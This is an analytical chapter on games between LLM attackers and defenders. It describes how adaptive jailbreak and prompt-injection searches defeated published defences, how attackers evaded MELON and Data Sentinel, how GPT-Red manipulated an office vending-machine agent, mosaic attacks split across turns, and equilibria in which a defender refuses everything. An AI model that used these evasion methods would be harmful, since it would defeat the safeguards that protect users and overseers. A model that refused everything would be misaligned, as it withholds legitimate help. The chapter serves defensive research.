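In the covering game, the attacker gained nothing by learning how often the defender covered each route, because the defender was already playing its best strategy. Trained models don't defend that well, so an attacker that knows a model's habits can usually exploit them. The attacker must first discover those habits, and how quickly it does so depends on its access to the model.

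An attacker with the least access has a fixed list of old attacks and sends each one once. With more access, it can query the defender and read the replies, see the probabilities the defender assigns to each token, or follow everything the defender writes and does before it answers. An attacker with full access can also inspect the defender's weights.

### More attempts and better ones

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared a fixed list of prompts with an attacker that can try again. They tested two small open models on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the fixed test, the defender received each benchmark prompt once. In the adaptive test, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompts and had up to ten attempts at each request, reading the defender's reply after each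 one.

The comparison covers three defences. A self-reminder adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat the text inside them as data. The layered defence does both and has the model check its reply before releasing it. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

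| Defence | Qwen, fixed list | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed list | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The fixed list made every defence look stronger than it was. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting did about equally well against the list, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder against ten attempts.

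The adaptive attacker makes more attempts than the fixed list and also reads the replies. To separate these advantages, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen with 100 of the requests, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. With no defence, the fixed list succeeded on 33 requests, the attacker without replies on 70, and the attacker with replies on 72. Against the layered defence, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. Neither gain from reading the replies was statistically significant.

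An attacker told only "failed" gains nothing from the feedback, because play stops at the first success and it could have written all ten prompts in advance and sent them in order. Most of the rise on Qwen therefore came from having more prompts to try. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much.

That may be true only of weak attackers. Mistral-7B received only the last six attempts, with each reply cut to 500 characters. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger attacker, an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it refined one attack step by step than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

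### How much a reply gives away

Information theory offers a way to measure what a reply teaches. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that is nearly always the same carries much less. If a defender refuses 999 attacks in 1,000, learning whether it refused the latest one is worth, on average,

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

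If an attacker needs $b$ bits to find a working attack and gets at most $I$ bits from each query, it needs at least $b/I$ queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that query counts closely followed this inverse relation in tests on seven language models. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning, or its scores for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), added about half a bit per query, and the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak fell from thousands to tens.

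These figures imply that ordinary replies leak very little. If an extra half bit per query cuts the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 100, the text alone must leak about 0.005 to 0.056 bits per query, roughly as much as an almost certain refusal would.

Token scores help the attacker because they reveal near misses. If the model refuses two prompts, but was 99% likely to refuse the first and 60% likely to refuse the second, the attacker knows to build on the second. An attacker can also get some of this information from the text of the defender's replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attacks. With only a record of success or failure, the search would have been little better than random, and Nasr and colleagues did not find token probabilities a useful score either. The search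 instead used the defender's replies and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model.

An attacker can also learn more from each reply by choosing its questions well. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible PINs into groups. Guessing one PIN at a time takes about 5,000 attempts on average, but 14 questions are enough if each answer halves the possibilities.

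Attackers can sometimes work out the scores even when they are withheld, because some interfaces let users raise or lower the chance of particular tokens and see how the output changes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) calculated that, when users can adjust up to 300 tokens at a time, any method needs at least 1.5 to 3.6 queries per score, depending on the precision required. The paper's best attack needed about one more query per score than this minimum.

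### Inside the defender

A model working as an agent may search the web, read files and run code before it answers, and its trajectory is the record of those steps. An attacker who sees only the final answer can tell whether the attack worked, but not why it failed. The trajectory also shows whether the model overlooked the planted instruction or read it and decided to ignore it, and each failure requires a different change to the attack.

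An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. It still has to test many changes, because text comes in discrete tokens and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. GCG, the gradient method described earlier, tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to produce a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable. They used one against a single defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning without gradients succeeded 98% of the time.

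Internal access made a larger difference in an earlier experiment on game-playing agents. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained attackers against 20 fixed opponents in a simulated football game. Black-box attackers saw only the state of play. Others also saw the opponent's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations inside its network, or all of these. The attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million.

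Both players observed the same state of play, and everything extra that the white-box attackers saw was a fixed function of that state. The extra access made good attacks easier to find but left the best-response payoff unchanged. The white-box attackers were still ahead after 50 million steps, so the black-box attackers could not have reached a best response. A black-box test can therefore seriously understate a defender's exploitability, even after long training.

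Developers have a reason to give their own attackers more access than outsiders will have. Casper and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots while an adversary disturbed their movements. Robots trained against white-box adversaries coped better when the researchers later changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI gave GPT-Red some information that an outsider might have and some that only a developer could easily provide. GPT-Red starts with a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and a place to put its attack. For prompt injection, that place is usually a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of files. GPT-Red can't change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of whatever it will alter. In one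 published example, GPT-Red had to make the defender break its developer's rules, and it saw those rules word for word.

GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the defender with a limited number of queries. It writes an attack to a file, and a tool inserts the text into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns the results. These sometimes include the full trajectory and often include log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. They may also include feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can write programs that test many variants at once.

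GPT-Red submits a final attack when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. Automatic checks, some using ordinary code and others using language models, reject attacks that a real adversary could not carry out. For instance, an attack may have to keep the format of a genuine tool response or stay within a certain length. Invalid attacks earn no reward. In jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation and prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form.

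The training procedure discards the practice runs, so the defender learns only from the final attack. This may make the game harder for the defender than deployment, where a company could notice and block an account that keeps sending failed attacks.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much queries help an attacker, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Without queries, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants. With queries it did much better, and GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 trained as an attacker, did better still. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain from queries came from the text of the replies and how much from the log-likelihoods or the judges' feedback.

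Another experiment tested which kind of attacker is best for training defenders. One group of defenders faced a frozen attacker that could not query them, a second faced a frozen attacker that could, and a third faced an attacker that learned alongside them. The third group improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Attackers that trained against a frozen defender became good at beating that defender but were worse against others, and they were more likely to rely on a narrow range of attacks.

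The same narrowing often occurred in self-play with only one defender, so GPT-Red trained against many. In one test, an early version trained against nine frozen defenders, and Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, apparently because the attacker had used its queries to find the particular weaknesses of the defender it faced. In Harsanyi's terms, the defender's identity was its type, and the attacker could learn that type by querying the defender.

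Bayoumi and colleagues found even less transfer between their two models. Only 7% of the attacks that succeeded against a defended Qwen also worked on Llama with the same defence. But they replayed each attack only once, and Llama was harder to attack in general.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the contest scenarios, with queries allowed, its success rate fell steadily, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written, once a human check had corrected one grading error. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that used planted text imitating the defender's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, OpenAI reported a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5, its leading model four months earlier (The Hacker News,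 2026).

GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks in harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the less successful half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept some datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

None of these figures measures the defender's exploitability. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The figure of under 4% is therefore the payoff of an attacker that could adapt during each attempt but had never trained against this defender. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 would better approximate a best response. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and planned to keep its automated red team running after release.

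### Knowing the defence and having more compute

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests 12 published defences against attackers that adapt to them. It distinguishes three levels of attacker access: the whole model with its gradients, output text with token scores, and output text alone. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to break it. These included gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

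| How the defence works | Defences | Result of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% success |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% success against PIGuard, 90% or more against the others |
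| Relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% or 95% success against MELON |

The results also depended on the underlying model. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest to attack, with attacks succeeding between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence used.

These attackers had much more compute than a fixed list requires, and some also knew how the defence worked. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of the paper on each defence, so its results combine the effects of both advantages.

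The attack on MELON separates the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a hidden dummy task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text and raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a standard injection succeeded 23% of the time. Evolutionary search raised this to 76% without any information about MELON, and to 95% with the paper and code. Searching therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowing the defence added another 19, eliminating about four fifths of the remaining failures.

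Running the same search for longer would probably not have helped the attacker as much as that knowledge did. The search could make 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues think several independent searches would do better than one long one, so extra compute might still have closed part of the gap. MELON also depends unusually heavily on secrecy, so knowledge may matter less against other defences.

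The human contestants didn't know that a defence might be present, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try. The results still show that a defence can fail even when nobody attacking it knows what it is. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell their human red-teamers about every defence in the system.

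### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that only the key to a military cipher should have to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened Kerckhoffs's principle to "the enemy knows the system". A leaked key is easy to replace, but a design is hard to replace and can leak through an employee, a captured device or prolonged testing. Keeping the design secret also prevents friendly experts from finding its faults.

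Patient testing is an especially serious threat to language models because anyone with an account can do it, and an attacker may be able to practise on a simulation, where the real defender can't see failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

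An attacker can also get past a defense that relies on a secret without learning the secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the detector fails. Nasr and colleagues found text that let the detector repeat the key but still redirected the main model to another task. Their attacker had an advantage, because its training score included how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which an outsider would not normally see. MELON's hidden dummy task had a similar weakness. One successful injection applied only when the agent was working on the user's real request, so it would have worked even if MELON had used a new dummy task each time.

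Keeping a defence secret makes attacks take more attempts, which protects the provider only if it can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Suppose an attack works once in 20 attempts if the attacker knows the defence and once in 1,000 if it doesn't. If the provider blocks the attacker after 20 attempts, the informed attacker has about a 64% chance of getting through ($1-0.95^{20}$), and the uninformed one about 2% ($1-0.999^{20}$). This benefit disappears if the attacker can keep opening new accounts, because even an uninformed attacker has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts.

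Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. This is the right standard, because an evaluation that relies on the attacker's ignorance becomes worthless once the design leaks. A developer can test its defences as if attackers knew everything about them and still keep the details private to slow attackers down.

Random draws, such as the choice of which conversations to inspect closely, are the closest thing a defender has to Kerckhoffs's key. The draw must affect whether the attack works, which Data Sentinel's key does not, and replies must not reveal it too quickly. A secret four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits. If each reply leaks 0.011 bits, an attacker needs at least about 1,200 queries to learn it, but at half a bit per reply, 27 may be enough. Drawing a new secret for every conversation keeps the attacker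 from adding up these small leaks across conversations.

### Feeding the attacker false signals

A defender could also try to mislead the attacker, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, propose. In their game, the attacker has a harmful intent and disguises it with a combination of skills, such as metaphor or technical jargon. Intent $i$ arises with probability $p(i)$. The defender divides a limited budget among all the pairs of intents and combinations. In the simplest version, the amount $r_{i,s}$ that it spends on intent $i$ and combination $s$, which is at most 1, is the probability that it stops that attack. An attacker that can find the weakest combination for each intent succeeds with probability

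$$1 - \sum_i p(i)\,\min_s r_{i,s}.$$

Suppose there are 10 equally likely intents, 100 combinations of skills and a budget of 5. Since the attacker looks for the weakest combination, the defender has to spread its effort evenly over all 100. If it spends the whole budget on one intent, it stops 5% of the attacks with that intent and none of the others. The attacker's value is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{5}{100} = 0.995.$$

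Wu and colleagues suggest that the defender create fake weak points. It appears to accept certain harmful requests but returns harmless, uninformative answers, so the attacker believes it has found a combination that works. The defender then knows which combination the attacker will use for each intent and can stop it completely with one unit of budget. Five units cover five of the ten intents, which reduces the attacker's value to 0.5.

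This result doesn't survive an attacker that expects to be misled. The proof assumes that the attacker always uses the combination that looks weakest. If the attacker instead ignores the signals and picks one of the 100 combinations at random, the probability that the defender stops it is

$$\sum_i\sum_s \tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{100}\times r_{i,s} = \tfrac{5}{1000} = 0.005,$$

however the defender divides its budget. The attacker's value is 0.995 again. In fact, Wu and colleagues give this random choice as the attacker's equilibrium strategy in the game without deception. The figure of 0.5 therefore can't be an equilibrium value once the attacker is free to ignore the signals. As shown earlier, a signal never lowers what a player can guarantee itself.

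An attacker that knows how the decoys work can do slightly better by avoiding them.

| What the attacker does with the apparent weak point | Probability of success when the defender covers five decoys |
|---|---|
| Trusts it | 0.5 |
| Ignores it and chooses at random | 0.995 |
| Avoids it | 1 |

Decoys may still be useful, because some attackers will fall for them. If a share $m$ of attackers trust the decoys and the rest avoid them, the average success rate is $1 - m/2$, which is below 0.995 whenever more than 1% of attackers are fooled. The threshold is low because an honest defender has to spread each unit of budget over 100 combinations, while a defender using decoys can concentrate it on one.

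A decoy will fool fewer attackers if they can easily check the answer. They will notice at once if code doesn't run, but might take weeks to discover a false step in a laboratory procedure. The model also leaves out the harm a decoy can do when the defender mistakes an honest user for an attacker. A refusal would only annoy that user, but they may believe a false answer and act on it.

Wu and colleagues' attacker normally probes a model with ten skills, finds the one the model defends against worst for each intent and then concentrates on it. To simulate the defence, the researchers forced the attacker to use the skills the model had defended against best. The rate at which it got useful answers past the filters fell by 40% on GPT-4, 60% on GPT-4.1 and 71% on GPT-3.5. These figures estimate how much success an attacker would lose if it relied completely on a false signal. The experiment doesn't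 settle whether attackers would be fooled, because the defender never sent a false signal and the attacker had no chance to reject one.

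## What the defender learns about the attacker's aim and past moves

An attacker can probe a model until it knows how the model tends to respond. The defender has a harder time learning about the attacker because it most needs to know the user's intent, which a malicious user will try to hide.

### One question from two kinds of user

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same question. The answer is useful to 990 of them and gives the other 10 the last piece of something harmful. The defender sees only the question, so it answers everyone with the same probability $a$. On average, it helps $990a$ people and completes $10a$ harms. At $a = 0.1$, that is 99 people helped and one harm. The ratio is the same for any other nonzero $a$, and the defender can avoid harm completely only by never answering.

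So randomising, which was valuable in the covering game, is useless here. The defender should always refuse if one harm outweighs 99 useful answers, and always answer otherwise.

Earlier turns of the conversation can improve the ratio, for example if 80% of the malicious users asked a certain question earlier but only 1% of the honest ones did.

| | Honest users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the earlier question | 9.9 | 8 |
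| Did not ask it | 980.1 | 2 |

If one harm cancels out the value of 200 useful answers, a defender that can't see the earlier turns should refuse everyone, for a total of 0. A defender that can see them should refuse the first group and answer the second, for a total of about 980 − 400 = 580, where the 400 accounts for the two harms it still completes. To prevent those too, it would need a clue that no malicious user can avoid leaving.

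Some attacks leave a trail of requests. In what La Malfa and colleagues call a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into fragments, each harmless on its own, and assembles the answers. The attacker can't skip a fragment because it needs every answer. A defender that remembers the fragments can notice when the set is nearly complete.

### Why the current prompt is not enough

La Malfa and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to what they call an ambiguous fragment. This is a prompt that can come at the end of two different sequences of prompts, one from a benign user and one from a malicious user, and that meets three conditions:

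1. **Benign usefulness.** After the benign sequence, any real answer is worth at least some amount $\beta > 0$ to the user, and a refusal is worth nothing.
2. **Malicious completion.** After the malicious sequence, any real answer completes the harm, and a refusal prevents it.
3. **Local safety.** No answer to the prompt is harmful on its own.

The first two conditions must hold however the defender replies at other turns, because the attacker controls its own prompts but not the replies. The attacker can follow a fixed script and be sure of reaching the final prompt.

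The proof generalizes the calculation above. A defender that sees only the current prompt answers it with the same probability $a$ after both sequences. The scripted attacker therefore succeeds with probability at least $a$, so a defender that never fails must have $a = 0$, and then the benign user gets nothing. The proof doesn't use the third condition, which excludes cases that an ordinary filter could catch by reading one exchange.

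The second condition, that every reply except a refusal completes the harm, is the most questionable. A real model can often give a general answer that helps an honest user but is too vague to help a malicious one. The theorem applies only where no such answer exists.

### Windows, summaries and full histories

Showing the defender a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct a game in which the benign and malicious users differ only in their first prompt, and the answer to the last prompt decides the outcome. By then the first prompt has dropped out of the window. So for each window length there is an attack that defeats it, though a long window may still stop most attacks that people try.

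The result assumes that the defender's window contains prompts but not its own replies. If the defender could see its replies, it could use them to keep information about earlier prompts. For example, it could add a particular phrase to every reply after a suspicious first prompt, preserving the warning indefinitely. Chat models usually see their recent replies, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them, although a model would have to learn to use its replies this way.

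La Malfa and colleagues propose a running summary, which they call a watchman. After each turn it updates its state $w_t$ from the previous state, the defender's last reply and the new prompt:

$$w_t = \delta_t(w_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The defender sees the new prompt and this state. To say when that is enough, call a history dangerous if a real answer now could lead to harm even if the defender refuses everything afterwards. A defender with a watchman can avoid all harm and still be useful under four conditions:

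- The summary never gives the same state to a dangerous history and a safe one.
- Whenever a benign user needs an answer, the history is safe.
- Refusing throughout a conversation never causes harm.
- If several benign users reach the same state with the same prompt, one answer can help them all.

The defender prevents harm by refusing in dangerous states and answering in safe ones. If a conversation contains any real answers, the defender gave the last one in a safe state and refused everything afterwards, so by the definition of a safe history no harm can follow. If the defender never gave a real answer, the third condition rules out harm.

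| What the defender sees | Can it avoid all harm and still be useful? |
|---|---|
| The current prompt | No, if there is an ambiguous fragment |
| A fixed window of recent prompts | Not in general, because the decisive prompt may be older |
| The current prompt and a running summary | Yes, under the four conditions |
| The full history | Yes, under the last three, since a full history merges nothing |

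The second condition can fail even if the defender remembers the whole conversation. If the two users in the earlier phone example type the same words from start to finish, the full history is dangerous, yet a benign user with that same history still needs an answer. The defender would need information from outside the conversation to tell the two users apart.

An attacker can also create this problem by spreading the fragments over several accounts. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a fully coordinated team is no more powerful than a single attacker, but in their model all the team's prompts reach the defender in one shared conversation. A provider that keeps each account's history separate has a coarser observation map and may see only harmless fragments.

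### What an exact summary costs

If a harmful request has $m$ fragments, an exact watchman may need $2^m$ states. If it gave the same state to two histories containing different sets of fragments, the attacker could send the fragments missing from one of the sets, completing the harmful request in that history but not in the other. The watchman would still be in the same state in both and couldn't tell them apart, so it needs a separate state for every subset of fragments.

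Thirty fragments require over a billion states, but these can be stored in 30 bits, as a checklist with 30 boxes. The hard part is knowing what to put on the checklist. If the watchman has stored 30 items and can only ask an oracle whether a particular subset, together with the new prompt, is harmful, it may have to ask about all $2^{30}$ subsets. If adding items never makes a harmful set harmless, one question is enough, because the watchman can ask about all the items at once. This assumption seems reasonable for most dangerous information.

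A watchman might also learn the harmful combination from labelled conversations. La Malfa and colleagues analyse a simple method that keeps only the fragments present in every harmful example. With 100 possible fragments, their formula shows that about 7,200 examples are enough to keep the error rate at or below 1%, with 95% confidence. But all the errors are missed attacks. If a fragment appears in every harmful example by chance, it stays on the list, and the watchman misses attacks that leave it out. Attackers will look for such gaps, so histories that make up 1% of the test set may make up all of the attacks.

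A monitor that must reliably catch the harmful combination may also have to refuse many harmless ones. Suppose any five of 20 fragments might form the harmful set (15,504 possibilities), and each labelled example contains at most ten fragments. La Malfa and colleagues' bound implies that a monitor that has seen ten examples and must flag the true set with 95% probability will also refuse harmless combinations at least 62% of the time, averaged over the possible sets.

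Missed dangers and false alarms also add up differently over a conversation. If the watchman misses a dangerous history with probability at most $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ at each turn, the chance of harm over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta_{\text{FN}}$. A 1% miss rate gives a bound of 20% over 20 turns. If the watchman wrongly flags a benign history with probability at most $\delta_{\text{FP}}$, the defender keeps at least $1-\delta_{\text{FP}}$ of its usefulness, however long the conversation, provided usefulness adds up turn by turn. In long conversations, the watchman should therefore err towards flagging. Both rates are worst cases over histories, so a deterministic filter that misses even one dangerous history has a miss rate of 100%.

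### Training against split requests

La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other in three-turn conversations. They used three open models and gave each role its own small set of weights on top of a frozen network. The table shows the percentage of malicious goals on which the attacker succeeded, first with both sides untrained and then with one side trained. The held-out goals come from the same collection as the training goals, unlike the WildJailbreak goals.

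| Model and test | Neither trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Benign prompts refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, held-out goals | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0.0, 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.4, 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, held-out goals | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0.0, 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 | 0.1, 10.6 |
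| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, held-out goals | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.0, 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 | not reported |

Training helped both sides, although few of the DeepSeek differences were statistically significant. In a separate test with Qwen, the trained attacker succeeded on 10.9% of goals against the trained defender and 23.5% against the untrained one, so the defender's training also helped against a stronger attacker. The paper also reports gains on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but according to the appendix, 475 of the set's 520 goals were in the training data. The main text incorrectly describes the set as out-of-distribution.

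The experiments don't test the theory about memory, because every trained defender saw the whole conversation. La Malfa and colleagues leave learned watchmen to future work. The timing of refusals hints at whether the defenders used the conversation history. A defender that recognises a mosaic should refuse more in later turns, when there are fragments to connect, and Gemma's extra refusals did shift toward later turns. Qwen refused more from the first turn, when there was no history to use, which looks more like general caution.

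The defender also had to connect the fragments with almost no help from the attacker, since at most 2.3% of the attacks referred explicitly to an earlier turn. Attackers often reused words and phrases that the defender had introduced, so a filter that read only the attacker's first prompts would have missed some of the relevant vocabulary.

### The equilibrium safety theorem, premise by premise

Liu and colleagues start instead from the end point of training. In their argument, described earlier, the judge gives an unsafe reply −1 and a safe reply between 0 and 1. The defender can always score at least zero by refusing, so at a Nash equilibrium no prompt can push its expected score below zero. The conclusion that the defender is safe on every prompt depends on three premises.

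The first premise is that refusal scores at least zero. If a judge gave −0.5 for some refusals, the same argument would show only that the defender's expected score on each prompt is at least −0.5. On a malicious prompt where the best safe reply scores 0, the defender could meet that bound while replying unsafely half the time.

The proof also requires an attacker that can send any prompt, because the defender isn't penalized for weaknesses the attacker can't reach. In training, the attacker rewrites the seeds it receives and earns a reward for preserving their intent. Liu and colleagues treat such requirements as constraints on the players. The guarantee then covers only attackers that satisfy these constraints, which real attackers have no reason to do.

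Finally, the judge has to be right from the prompt and the reply alone, which is impossible for some prompts because the sender's intent is hidden. In the example with 1,000 users, if a useful answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1, the average score for answering is 0.98. The defender will therefore always answer, and all ten malicious users will get what they want. The theorem holds for the average score, but "safe on every prompt" has no clear meaning when the same reply is safe for one sender and harmful for another.

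The proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. For a defender that randomises, the guarantee covers only the average score, which still limits how often it can lapse. If it replies unsafely with probability $u$, and its safe replies score $s$ on average, then

$$-u + (1-u)s \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If no safe reply can score above zero, as with a plainly malicious prompt, $u$ must be zero and the guarantee still holds. But if safe replies score 1, the defender could give unsafe replies up to half the time.

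Such lapses can occur only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send at equilibrium, because on any other prompt the defender would gain by replacing the unsafe reply with a refusal. Suppose the attacker can send a malicious request, for which the best score is 0, or a delicate but legitimate question, for which a careful answer scores 0.8 and an unsafe one −1. The defender always refuses the request, and it answers the question carefully 60% of the time and unsafely the other 40%. Its average score on the question is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, which is higher than the 0 it gets on the request, so the attacker prefers to send the request. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, but an ordinary user who asks the question gets an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

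### A stronger equilibrium, and what training achieved

The subgame perfect equilibrium in *MAGIC* rules out this example, because the defender must answer the delicate question as well as it can even though the attacker never sends it. The theorem assumes only that every prompt has some fallback reply that scores at least zero. Any reply the equilibrium defender might give then has the highest score available, so each reply is safe, not only the replies on average.

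The stronger guarantee still depends on the judge, and there is no particular reason to expect training to reach this equilibrium rather than an ordinary one. *MAGIC* trains the players in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker sends, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well that training generalises.

The results were nevertheless good. The table gives percentages for three open models on disguised prompts from WildJailbreak.

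| | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 | 40.2 | 7.6 |
| Successful attacks, Llama 3.1-8B | 65.9 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Benign prompts answered, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Benign prompts answered, Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| Benign prompts answered, Llama 3.1-8B | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.8 |

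Qwen3Guard judged safety in these tests and also supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training, so the results may overstate the method's benefit. In a separate test of the 7B model with GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC showed a smaller improvement. PAIR attacks succeeded against it 25.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the original model and 31.9% for Self-RedTeam.

MAGIC helped much less when the attack was spread over several turns. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, tried ten plans for each request. At least one plan worked for 94.9% of requests against the original 7B model, and for 85.4% after MAGIC training. During that training, the defender answers one rewritten prompt at a time, so it gets no practice in connecting earlier turns, even though it can see them during a multi-turn attack.

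### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the game of Liu and colleagues has equilibria with very different defenders. In one, the attacker sends only prompts for which no real answer scores above zero. The defender refuses everything, which is a best response to those prompts, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's score below zero. In another, an ideal defender handles malicious prompts safely and gives excellent answers to benign ones. The attacker again sends only malicious prompts, and the score is again zero. The two defenders differ only on prompts the attacker never sends, so they can't be distinguished by their scores.

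Subgame perfection rules out the first equilibrium if good answers to benign prompts score above zero, because refusing those prompts is then a mistake whether or not the attacker sends them. If the game scores only harm, no response to any prompt scores better than a refusal, so the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything is still subgame perfect.

Benign seeds solve the problem more directly. When the attacker is randomly given a harmful or benign seed, it can't keep benign prompts out of the game, and a defender that refuses them loses reward. *MAGIC* gives the defender 1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one, then adds 0.5 if the defender chose correctly between refusing and answering and subtracts 0.5 if it didn't. If answering a harmful prompt always produces a harmful reply, the scores are as follows.

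| Defender's policy | Harmful seed | Benign seed | Average over an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer everything | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Refuse harmful prompts, answer benign ones | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Refusing everything still scores better than answering everything, but a defender can gain another half point by telling the prompts apart. It has to do this from the text because it never sees the seed's label. If it saw the label, it could get full marks without learning anything it could use on a real person's question.

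If a prompt is harmful with probability $m$, refusing it earns $0.5 + m$ on average and answering earns $1.5 - 3m$, so answering is better only when $m$ is below 25%. An attacker that makes harmful and benign seeds look identical brings $m$ to 50%, and the defender goes back to refusing. Benign seeds therefore remove the incentive for blanket refusal only to the extent that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

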